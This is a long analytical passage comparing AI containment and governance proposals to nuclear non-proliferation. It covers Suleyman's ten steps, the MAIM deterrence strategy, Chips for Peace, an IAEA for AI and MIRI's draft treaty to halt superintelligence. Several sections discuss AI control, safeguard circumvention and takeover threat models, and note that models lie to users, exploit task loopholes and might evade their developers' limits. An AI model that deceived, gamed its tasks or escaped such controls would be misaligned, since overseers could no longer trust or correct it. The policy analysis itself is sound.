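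Suleyman has two objections to simply stopping: companies and governments are unlikely to give up something so valuable, and societies whose technology stagnates tend to collapse. The second objection is weak against most real proposals, because a society that paused one kind of AI model would still have the rest of its technology.

He also thinks people turn to regulation too easily. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling it "the classic pessimism-averse answer". Pessimism aversion is his term for the habit of looking away from frightening possibilities. Regulators move slowly, and their governments are already struggling with distrust, inequality and polarised politics.

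Suleyman intends containment to be broader than regulation. An extract from the third chapter, *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, adds to the glossary's definition that the power to control or close down technologies applies "at any stage of their development or deployment" and sometimes includes stopping a technology from spreading at all. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Containment for AI*, Suleyman rules out both a general halt and a sealed box. The aim is "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled", though societies should still be capable, "at the limit, of saying no".

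### The ten steps

Suleyman's plan has ten layers. It begins with the code of an AI model or the DNA in a laboratory and works outwards to treaties and public opinion.

| Step | What would happen | Nearest nuclear measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Technical safety | A research programme on the scale of Apollo, a legal minimum for companies' safety spending, and a reliable off switch | Coded locks on warheads |
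| 2. Audits | Outsiders test models, attack them to find weaknesses, and record what goes wrong | IAEA safeguards |
| 3. Choke points | Governments restrict scarce inputs such as advanced chips to gain time | The Combined Development Trust and the suppliers' trigger list |
| 4. Makers | Developers build in controls from the start, and critics go to work alongside them | Physicists' part in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
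| 5. Businesses | Companies adopt legal forms that tie profit to a social purpose | None: the United States began with public ownership |
| 6. Government | States license developers, hire experts, and tax capital and automation | The Atomic Energy Commission |
| 7. Alliances | Countries agree a treaty against spread and create an international audit body | The NPT and the IAEA |
| 8. Culture | Developers report failures openly so that others can learn from them | Reactor operators' sharing of safety lessons after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 |
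| 9. Movements | The public demands controls | Campaigns against nuclear tests before the partial ban of 1963 |
| 10. Coherence | Someone makes sure that the other nine fit together | The combination of the NPT, inspections and export rules |

The locks on nuclear weapons are a good precedent for technical safety. After a congressional committee found in 1960 that American control over some weapons in Europe was very weak, the United States began fitting warheads with devices that prevent anyone without a code from arming them. Engineers could do this because they understood exactly how a warhead worked. Nobody understands a large AI model nearly as well, which is part of Suleyman's case for much more safety research. When he wrote the book, only a few hundred people worked on AI safety, compared with tens of thousands in AI research overall.

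Suleyman was more specific about audits in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (Wiblin, 2023). Asked which of the AI companies' voluntary promises should become law, he said developers should have to disclose the size of their latest model. He also wanted rules against models that coach people in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These proposals are more like nuclear safeguards than most of his others, although an AI auditor has to find out what a model might do in response to clever prompts, whereas an IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium.

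Choke points would only slow dangerous technologies down. In 2023 Suleyman thought the leverage they provide might last about five years, and he wanted researchers and regulators to use the time. The Combined Development Trust is a discouraging precedent, because its near-monopoly on uranium gave the United States only a few extra years.

The steps for makers and businesses depend on companies restraining themselves, and Suleyman's career suggests how hard that is. He was at DeepMind, which Google owned, when Google announced an outside ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later. His next company, Inflection, was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a social purpose as well as profit. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff. Both episodes are discouraging, though neither shows that such structures can't work.

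Government licensing and a treaty would give the other measures legal force. The treaty would work roughly as the NPT does, and a new body that Suleyman calls the AI Audit Authority would check compliance. He also cites the ban on blinding laser weapons and the phasing out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as precedents for treaties. Both were easier cases, because few armies had come to depend on blinding lasers and manufacturers soon had substitutes for CFCs. The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that containment must include ways to guarantee access to advanced systems, which resembles the bargain in Article IV of the NPT.

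Suleyman admires industries that share what they learn from accidents, and he wants AI developers to do the same. He thinks public pressure is just as necessary. In Roland Berger's *AI and society*, he compares containment to climate policy, where he says a meaningful response began only when ordinary people made it a priority. Of the steps he proposes, public pressure has the least in common with non-proliferation, which diplomats practised mostly in private.

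Coherence, the tenth step, matters because the steps could easily interfere with one another. For example, a rule that developers must publish their failures could teach attackers how to repeat them. Wiblin describes this step a little differently, as looking for a new, fairly stable balance rather than relying too much on delay. Suleyman took some of this thinking from the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose formula for biological threats is "delay, detect, defend".

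Only choke points, licensing and the treaty would keep a capability from anyone who wanted it. The other seven steps limit the harm done by people who already have it, make the rules easier to enforce, or build support for them. If AI has no good choke point, much of the plan could survive, but it would resemble aircraft regulation more than plutonium control.

### Openness and censorship

One passage about openness has drawn more suspicion than the rest of the plan. P2P Foundation quotes Suleyman as writing that "some measure of anti-proliferation is necessary" and then "let's not shy away from the facts; that means real censorship". The censorship might extend well beyond national borders. He concedes that some people will see this as American hegemony or Western arrogance, "perhaps rightly", and that he isn't always sure what the right balance is. But he firmly believes that "complete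 openness will push humanity off the narrow path".

Shapiro (2023), in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, quotes the same passage with "beyond" instead of "well beyond" national borders. Shapiro is unsure what Suleyman means but dislikes the sound of it. That reaction is fair, because the passage might mean very different things: stopping companies from publishing a dangerous model, stopping scientists from publishing a method, or forcing other countries to do either.

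His comments on open-weight models suggest that he is thinking mainly of the first. He told Wiblin that he did not object to the open models of 2023 but worried about models two to four orders of magnitude larger, because an individual with a copy might have the power of an organisation or even a state. Someone had told him that preventing this would be like stopping rain by catching it in your hands. He called that "a very good rebuttal" but said that people had to discuss the problem anyway. He also expected developers to be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, so by his timetable the discussion is already due.

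Because Suleyman is willing to use censorship, his position is closer to the alternatives than his definition suggests. The secrecy rules of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act are a nuclear precedent for such censorship, and they did not stop Britain from building a bomb.

### Objections to the plan

Reviewers generally liked Suleyman's diagnosis more than his remedies. In Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs call the policy proposals the book's "most provocative and problematic aspect", and note that three-quarters of the book argues that containment is not possible. A review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, objects that Suleyman himself admits his options are unrealistic. Diplomatic Courier calls the steps "generally sensible" but expects political inertia and geopolitics to obstruct them.

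Shapiro's criticisms are more precise. He asks why companies would spend 20 per cent of their research budgets on safety when they could be rushing out products. Suleyman has an answer to this one, which is that the law would make them. On the proposed anti-proliferation treaty, Shapiro objects that the book does not explain how anyone would enforce it, and there Suleyman has no good answer. (The NPT has a similar weakness, because of the Security Council veto.)

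Shapiro also points out that banning AI in political advertising would violate the First Amendment. Suleyman had included a ban on electioneering with AI among the rules he wanted to make mandatory. But when he explained the ban to Wiblin, he described large providers forbidding such electioneering in their terms of service, which would make it "a little bit more difficult". This version would be legal, because the First Amendment limits governments, not companies. But it would not restrict the open models that campaigns could already download.

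Another complaint is that the book exaggerates the danger. Shapiro reminded readers in 2023 that AI had been through "winters", when progress stalled and funding shrank, and that another might give societies time to adapt. No such winter has come. He also expected ordinary law and public disgust to slow the worst abuses. When a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison for three years, and Shapiro knew of no similar reports since. That case is reassuring about scientists who want recognition for their work, but much less so about someone secretly making a pathogen at home.

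Suleyman accepts that each of his worst scenarios may be unlikely, but he reasonably argues that even a slim chance of such a large disaster deserves urgent attention. His other reply, that sceptics suffer from pessimism aversion, is weak. It may explain why some people dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Joint Force Quarterly (2025) criticises Suleyman's book for focusing on the nation-state and argues that containment has to be international. Suleyman does include treaties, but national governments would negotiate them and do the licensing. He told Wiblin that he relies on the state because, under legal limits, it is good at keeping power in check and redistributing wealth. A harder problem is that his book predicts the new technologies will badly weaken states, while his plan needs them to do more.

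The most personal objection is that Suleyman builds what he warns about. In 2023 Inflection was assembling one of the world's largest supercomputers, and he expected to train a model with 10 to 100 times the compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. When Wiblin asked whether this would speed up the race he wanted to slow, Suleyman replied that the main danger to states was the spread of powerful models, and that training one at that scale was not dangerous. He argued that other companies would build such models anyway, and that by taking part he could influence the rules, as he had when Inflection and six other companies made safety commitments at the White House. He added that, when the time came, he would step back from autonomy and from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself.

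The first part of this is consistent with his theory. But a reader who commented on the interview pointed out that a company selling access to a closed model still puts much of the model's power in the hands of customers everywhere. The reader also thought that the head of an AI company should at least try to arrange a slowdown with the four or five other companies that mattered before deciding it was hopeless. Suleyman's claim that others would build the models anyway, which is a common argument at AI companies and one that any of them can use, is also hard to reconcile with the book's insistence that the people driving a technology must take responsibility for where it leads.

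Commercial pressure has grown since then. In Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*, Suleyman estimates that competing at the frontier of AI will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade. Asked why Microsoft would stay cautious, he cites its reputation for being careful.

### From containing a technology to containing a system

In 2023 Suleyman told Wiblin that the obsession with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, had been a distraction. He said AI pursuing its own goals would become a legitimate worry in perhaps eight to twelve years. By November 2025 he was leading a superintelligence team at Microsoft, and how to control such systems had become his main subject.

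Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, gives "containment" a narrower meaning. He uses it for securing and controlling a system, as distinct from aligning it, which means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do both continually, because the systems would keep improving, and he writes that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how. This sense of containment is close to the sealed box that his 2024 essay set aside, though he still wants the social and legal controls around it.

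His alternative is "humanist superintelligence", by which he means systems that are superhuman in particular fields, have limited autonomy and remain under human control. His leading example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at best. In late 2025 he also told The National (2025) that regulators would need to limit AI's ability to improve itself and to act with "complete autonomy".

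Specialised systems are probably easier to contain, but MAI-DxO is less specialised than it looks. It works by directing general-purpose language models, which somebody still has to build and control. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and feel supported, also has a broad range of uses. Suleyman lists omni-use among the features that make AI hard to contain, and his good reasons for including it apply to his own products. He also acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

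In January 2026 Suleyman argued that the industry was confusing containment with alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by *Microsoft AI CEO*. Unless containment comes first, he added, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". LatestLY also reported the warning. Nuclear safeguards rest on similar reasoning, since they don't depend on trusting a government's intentions. If developers are wrong about an AI system's goals, limits on its access and powers might still hold. But those limits have to withstand a system that may be better than its developers at finding ways around them.

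He has since applied this argument to a competitor. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman insists AI systems are not conscious and thinks Anthropic's training of its model Claude could make AI impossible to control. By December 2026 he had gone further, saying that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). *Microsoft AI chief* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that this followed statements on safety and human oversight from OpenAI and Anthropic.

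Suleyman now accepts stopping development of some systems, apparently leaving each developer to judge its own. In his 2025 essay, he asked who should judge whether a superintelligence was safe enough, but did not answer. He gives part of an answer in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), calling on the leading laboratories to coordinate and to disclose to third parties how capable their models are. If those third parties found a model too dangerous to build, they would still need a government to stop its development.

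## The case for non-proliferation of dangerous AI by states

Suleyman relies on governments for enforcement, but he doesn't explain how one government would stop another, or a terrorist group, from getting dangerous AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from that problem in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. They follow the nuclear model closely and want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

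"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments deter rival powers from racing to superintelligence, keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and compete in safer ways, such as by making more chips and drones. It compares this competition to the Cold War containment of the Soviet Union, so it treats containment and non-proliferation as separate policies.

### Which capabilities, and who should not have them

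They don't want to restrict AI in general. They argue that a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should limit it if it favours attackers and could do catastrophic harm. They think expert-level virology and advanced hacking meet both conditions. A virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a cure, and many power and water companies run software that goes unpatched for years. (They accept that software with frequent updates, such as a web browser, is easier to defend.)

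Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. If it failed for lack of practical skill, an AI model might help a similar group make up some of that lack. By early 2025, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, some AI systems without safeguards beat experts on many virology tests, though answering questions is easier than growing a virus.

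*Superintelligence Strategy* excludes China from the "rogue actors" to be denied dangerous AI. It accepts that China has advanced AI, much as the NPT accepted five nuclear-weapon states, in the hope that China will help keep the technology from terrorists. As a precedent it cites the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure weapons and nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. But the paper is inconsistent about China's role, because its example of smuggling is a firm in Singapore that illegally reroutes chips to China. China has good reason to help keep chips from terrorists, but none to help the United States restrict its own supply.

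### Chips, weights and safeguards

The non-proliferation part of the strategy has three elements, which borrow from older controls on weapons of mass destruction:

| Element | Nuclear precedent | Chemical precedent | Biological precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute security: tracking advanced chips | Export controls on uranium and plutonium; cameras that reveal tampering | Export controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons | Export controls on dangerous pathogens |
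| Information security: protecting weights and research ideas | Secrecy about weapon designs | None given | Secrecy about methods for making bioweapons; the treaty banning such weapons |
| AI security: safeguards in and around models | Safety assessments before a reactor starts; strict liability for accidents | Plants that automatically neutralise a chemical if someone tries to remove it | Customer screening by DNA synthesis companies |

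Under compute security, a company selling advanced chips would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would verify the disposal of any the owner declared broken or obsolete. This resembles nuclear material accounting, though chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution.

Chips can also help enforce restrictions on their own use. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to travel between it and known landmarks. The estimate would be accurate enough to show which country the chip is in, and the chip could switch itself off if it wasn't allowed there. It could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed a digital licence. Hendrycks and colleagues think updates to the chips' built-in software could add these features without a new design,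 though they don't expect the features to stop every smuggler.

The evidence given for the importance of chips is a correlation of more than 0.95 between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This supports the view that compute is very important, but it doesn't make compute much like fissile material. A group with half the plutonium it needs can't build a bomb, while a group with half the chips it needs can train for twice as long or accept a somewhat weaker model.

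Information security includes ordinary measures, such as closing the blinds during internal presentations and giving access to model weights only to staff who need it. Governments would help companies vet employees and would share what they know about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

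These measures are meant to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not China. That limit is realistic, because defending against the world's best spies could take years and might mean removing the Chinese researchers who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. But if China can steal an American model, terrorists can try to steal it from China, so the model's security depends on the less careful of the two governments.

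AI security covers models that the public can use. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. They would also use managed access, giving sensitive tools only to vetted users, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous customer could not. Some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded. One success may be enough, though, if the attacker shares the method. The safeguards also depend on information security, because anyone with a copy of the weights can remove them.

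The strategy departs from the nuclear model on licensing. Hendrycks and colleagues want compulsory government tests, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. But they would not require AI developers to have a licence, since best practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. Instead, the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause severe harm. This gives companies a good reason to be careful, but its effect is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and a pandemic would cost far more than that.

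### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Keeping chips from terrorists doesn't stop a government that already has hundreds of thousands of them from building dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried that such a government might start an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

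A government that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) therefore predicts that rivals will sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and that governments that understand this will hold back. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

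Sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference with training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres might follow, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Large data centres are hard to protect from all this. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

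Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, but that the two governments would have to work to keep it stable. They propose that the two governments tell each other what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. AI systems might one day inspect data centres and report only whether the owner was breaking the rules.

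In their view, states need both non-proliferation and deterrence. Deterrence works only on governments that respond to threats, so chips must not reach groups that don't. Non-proliferation leaves the great powers with their chips, so deterrence is needed to restrain them. A treaty would not be enough, they argue, because each side would suspect the other of secret work, whereas the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections.

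### Red lines, visibility and escalation

Critics have focused on MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, support the non-proliferation measures but doubt that AI deterrence would work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence may come in many small steps, none of which seems to justify a war.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, develops this objection. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so ordinary commercial work could bring a government very close to a recursion, in which AI systems run the research. Once that began, rivals might have little time to respond.

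Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own is a clear enough red line, and that most forecasts would give rivals months or years to act. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying the threshold, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But rivals might not notice AI systems designing their successors, as they would a grid failure, and the government running the systems could call it routine use of AI tools.

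AI researchers also disagree about red lines. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the abstract risk that worries people.

Even if the line were clear, governments would have to detect when a rival crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular. Governments are supposed to get rivals to accept inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish violations they can't see without inspections.

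Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM needs good visibility to work. Their better answer is that most AI companies have weak security, so capable spies should be able to learn a great deal without anyone's permission.

Sabotage may also only delay a programme. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, that a government that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

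Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even then, because a determined government would have to spend heavily on protection and its rivals would learn what it intended. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that governments would hold back.

The most serious worry is that sabotage could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. If they did carry it out, the result could be far worse than a delayed AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja think that racing creates this danger anyway, and that agreeing on the steps of escalation would at least let governments warn each other early.

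*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a position between the two. It accepts that deterrence could lead to war but notes that a race could too, and that slower development would give researchers more time to make AI safe. It also predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. This is a good argument for slowing down, but sabotage is not the only way to do that. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make AI infrastructure more resilient, whereas MAIM depends on that infrastructure remaining easy to sabotage.

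### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, relies more on rewards than on threats. Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, modelled his proposal on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Countries that joined would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate the most capable AI models that anyone developed or used on their territory.
2. They would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries.
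3. They would keep chips and high-risk models from countries outside the agreement.

The benefits would compensate members for the burden of following the rules, and the restrictions would stop outsiders from undercutting those rules. The regulation would be fairly narrow. If tests showed that a model could not contribute to a global catastrophe, each country would decide for itself how to treat it.

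The United States and its allies had the leverage to start such a scheme because, in 2024, they contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands could make the most advanced machines for printing them.

Atoms for Peace is an awkward model, since it probably sped up proliferation. O'Keefe recognises that a country might accept chips or weights and then leave the agreement. Some of the benefits he suggests, such as cash or subsidised access to models hosted abroad, avoid this problem. India kept its Canadian reactor after the 1974 test, but a supplier can cut off remote access to a model at once. This also makes remote access a less attractive reward, because a government may not want its hospitals to depend on a service that Washington could switch off.

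O'Keefe expects the restrictions on outsiders to resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War. COCOM mainly targeted the Soviet bloc, so it was closer to Kennan's containment than to non-proliferation, though members of O'Keefe's scheme would also have to accept limits on themselves. He leaves open whether China could join, and admits that the scheme would be much weaker if China stayed outside and built its own advanced chip industry. He also admits that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies, and even more lenient with their own military projects.

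### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted it to inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2023 that governments might begin with a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and one day add an equivalent of the IAEA. In 2025 he proposed a joint research centre modelled on CERN and an IAEA-like institute to monitor unsafe projects.

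Some nuclear policy experts also supported the idea. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) proposed that the American and Chinese presidents start with private talks, and that countries with advanced AI later negotiate the creation of an agency like the IAEA.

More recently, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for global standards and said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the effort (eNCA, *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive also urged global cooperation at the UN (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Standards would be useful, but someone would still have to check whether companies met them.

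An AI agency could copy much of the IAEA's work. Governments would have to declare their large data centres, and the agency would need to send inspectors, install cameras and seals, and report violations to the Security Council. The IAEA can already do the same at nuclear plants and, under the Additional Protocol, at some undeclared sites. It also sets safety standards and helps its members use nuclear technology peacefully. Similar help from an AI agency would give poorer countries a reason to join.

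Hatz, who reviewed 43 works on the nuclear comparison, found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress the limits of the model. The IAEA has no general right to inspect the countries with the most dangerous technology. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their weapons programmes, or even on all their civilian plants. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI models, so an AI agency with the same exemption would miss most of what it was supposed to inspect.

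An AI agency would also need the power to stop dangerous AI projects. IAEA inspectors can only report what they find, so *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) overstates the IAEA's authority when it describes the agency as an example of "veto power". Inspectors' reports may give governments time to act before diverted material becomes a weapon, but a company could publish a model's weights in an afternoon. An AI agency might therefore have to approve the largest training runs or releases in advance. The IAEA does not do this even for reactors. National regulators license those, and the IAEA's safety standards are generally not binding on them.

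The agency's experts would also need authority to change the limits without waiting for governments to agree. The "significant quantity" of plutonium has been set at 8 kg for decades, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, and a limit that governments had to renegotiate each time would soon be out of date. The United States has shown little interest in handing over such powers. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

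## The case for a halt

Supporters of a halt think some technologies would be unsafe no matter who owned them, so nobody should build them. Most plans for containing AI assume instead that somebody could own the most powerful systems safely, whether a licensed company, the United States or a club of governments.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He thought their products could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they might copy themselves, as an engineered microbe can, while a bomb explodes only once. These technologies also needed no rare material or large plant, so a small group with the right knowledge might be able to use them. Joy called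 this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy didn't think defences would help. Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet that would attack dangerous self-copying machines. Joy replied that it might attack the living world instead, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought the only realistic option was what he called relinquishment, which meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous, even if they had to give up pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

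Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and a treaty banned such weapons in 1972. Joy thought the United States stopped because these weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to copy, so it would have been inventing them for its enemies. That is a good reason not to invent something, but the precedent gives much less reason to expect other countries to follow. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspectors to catch violations, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

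MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) objected that it was arrogant to think human reasoning could predict where research would lead. But if people can't predict the effects of research, they can't promise that those effects will be harmless either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil raised a better objection when he asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling new treatments because somebody might misuse the same techniques. Joy wanted to give up only the most dangerous work, but he didn't specify which work that was, and his three fields included much of modern medicine. Later supporters of a halt have asked for much less.

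### If nobody can control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop only the development of superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the argument and proposes a treaty based on it.

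The argument starts with training, which sets an AI model's weights automatically. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody understands the weights well enough to give it a chosen goal. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it. A far more capable system with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Engineers usually learn from failures, but people might not survive this one to learn from it.

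If that is right, a careful American company, the Chinese government and a terrorist group would all lose control of the system, with the same result. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could let five states keep the bomb because a warhead does nothing until someone uses it. A superintelligence might act without its owner, so limiting ownership would not remove that danger. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, compares the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between a person and a mouse, and questions whether it makes sense to talk of controlling such a system.

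Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk. This is a strong reason to stop, but it is a different argument from the claim that ownership doesn't matter. If a superintelligence would probably obey its owner, then who owns it matters enormously, and a government that expects its rival to build one may take the risk of building one too. Scher and colleagues also warn that an obedient superintelligence could leave between one and ten people with unprecedented power.

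### The draft agreement

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

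The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the end of 2024, took about three times that much computation to train. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that were already over the limit in mid-2025, but they could not retrain them heavily.

Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared site within 120 days. Smaller clusters could stay where they were, because they are too slow to break the main limit quickly. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so to reach the lower limit they would need

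10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week.

The upper limit is a hundred times higher, so reaching it would take about two years.

This calculation holds only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, and the same small cluster could do in about nine days what once took it two years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the paper describes as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

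The agreement would therefore also ban research into better training methods. This is probably its most controversial provision, and the paper admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would probably affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, since few others have the skills to do this research.

Many of the draft's provisions come from nuclear agreements and other arms control treaties:

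| Provision | Precedent |
| --- | --- |
| A preamble that promises access to safe uses of AI | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| A council that oversees the technical staff | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
| A numerical limit on training | The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, agreed in 1974 |
| A register of where the chips are | American and Soviet exchanges of data on missile sites under the START I treaty of 1991 |
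| Special inspections of suspected cheats | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Inspections in Taiwan, which makes most AI chips | IAEA inspections there, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Despite these borrowings, the draft differs from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the most important point. It has no equivalent of the five nuclear-weapon states, so the United States and China would have to stop too. In this respect it is closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, under which any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. Likewise, under MIRI's draft, members would assume that anyone training a model in breach of the limits was trying to build superintelligence. But the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have given the dangerous work to an international body, whereas MIRI wants nobody to do it until researchers have solved the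 alignment problem, which could take decades.

The draft also has a problem that Baruch tried to solve. The United States and China would each have a veto on the governing council, so the council could hardly act against either of them.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, but warn that delay could make it inadequate. Once AI systems can do much of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models. That point may be close. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

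### Four ways to stop or slow down

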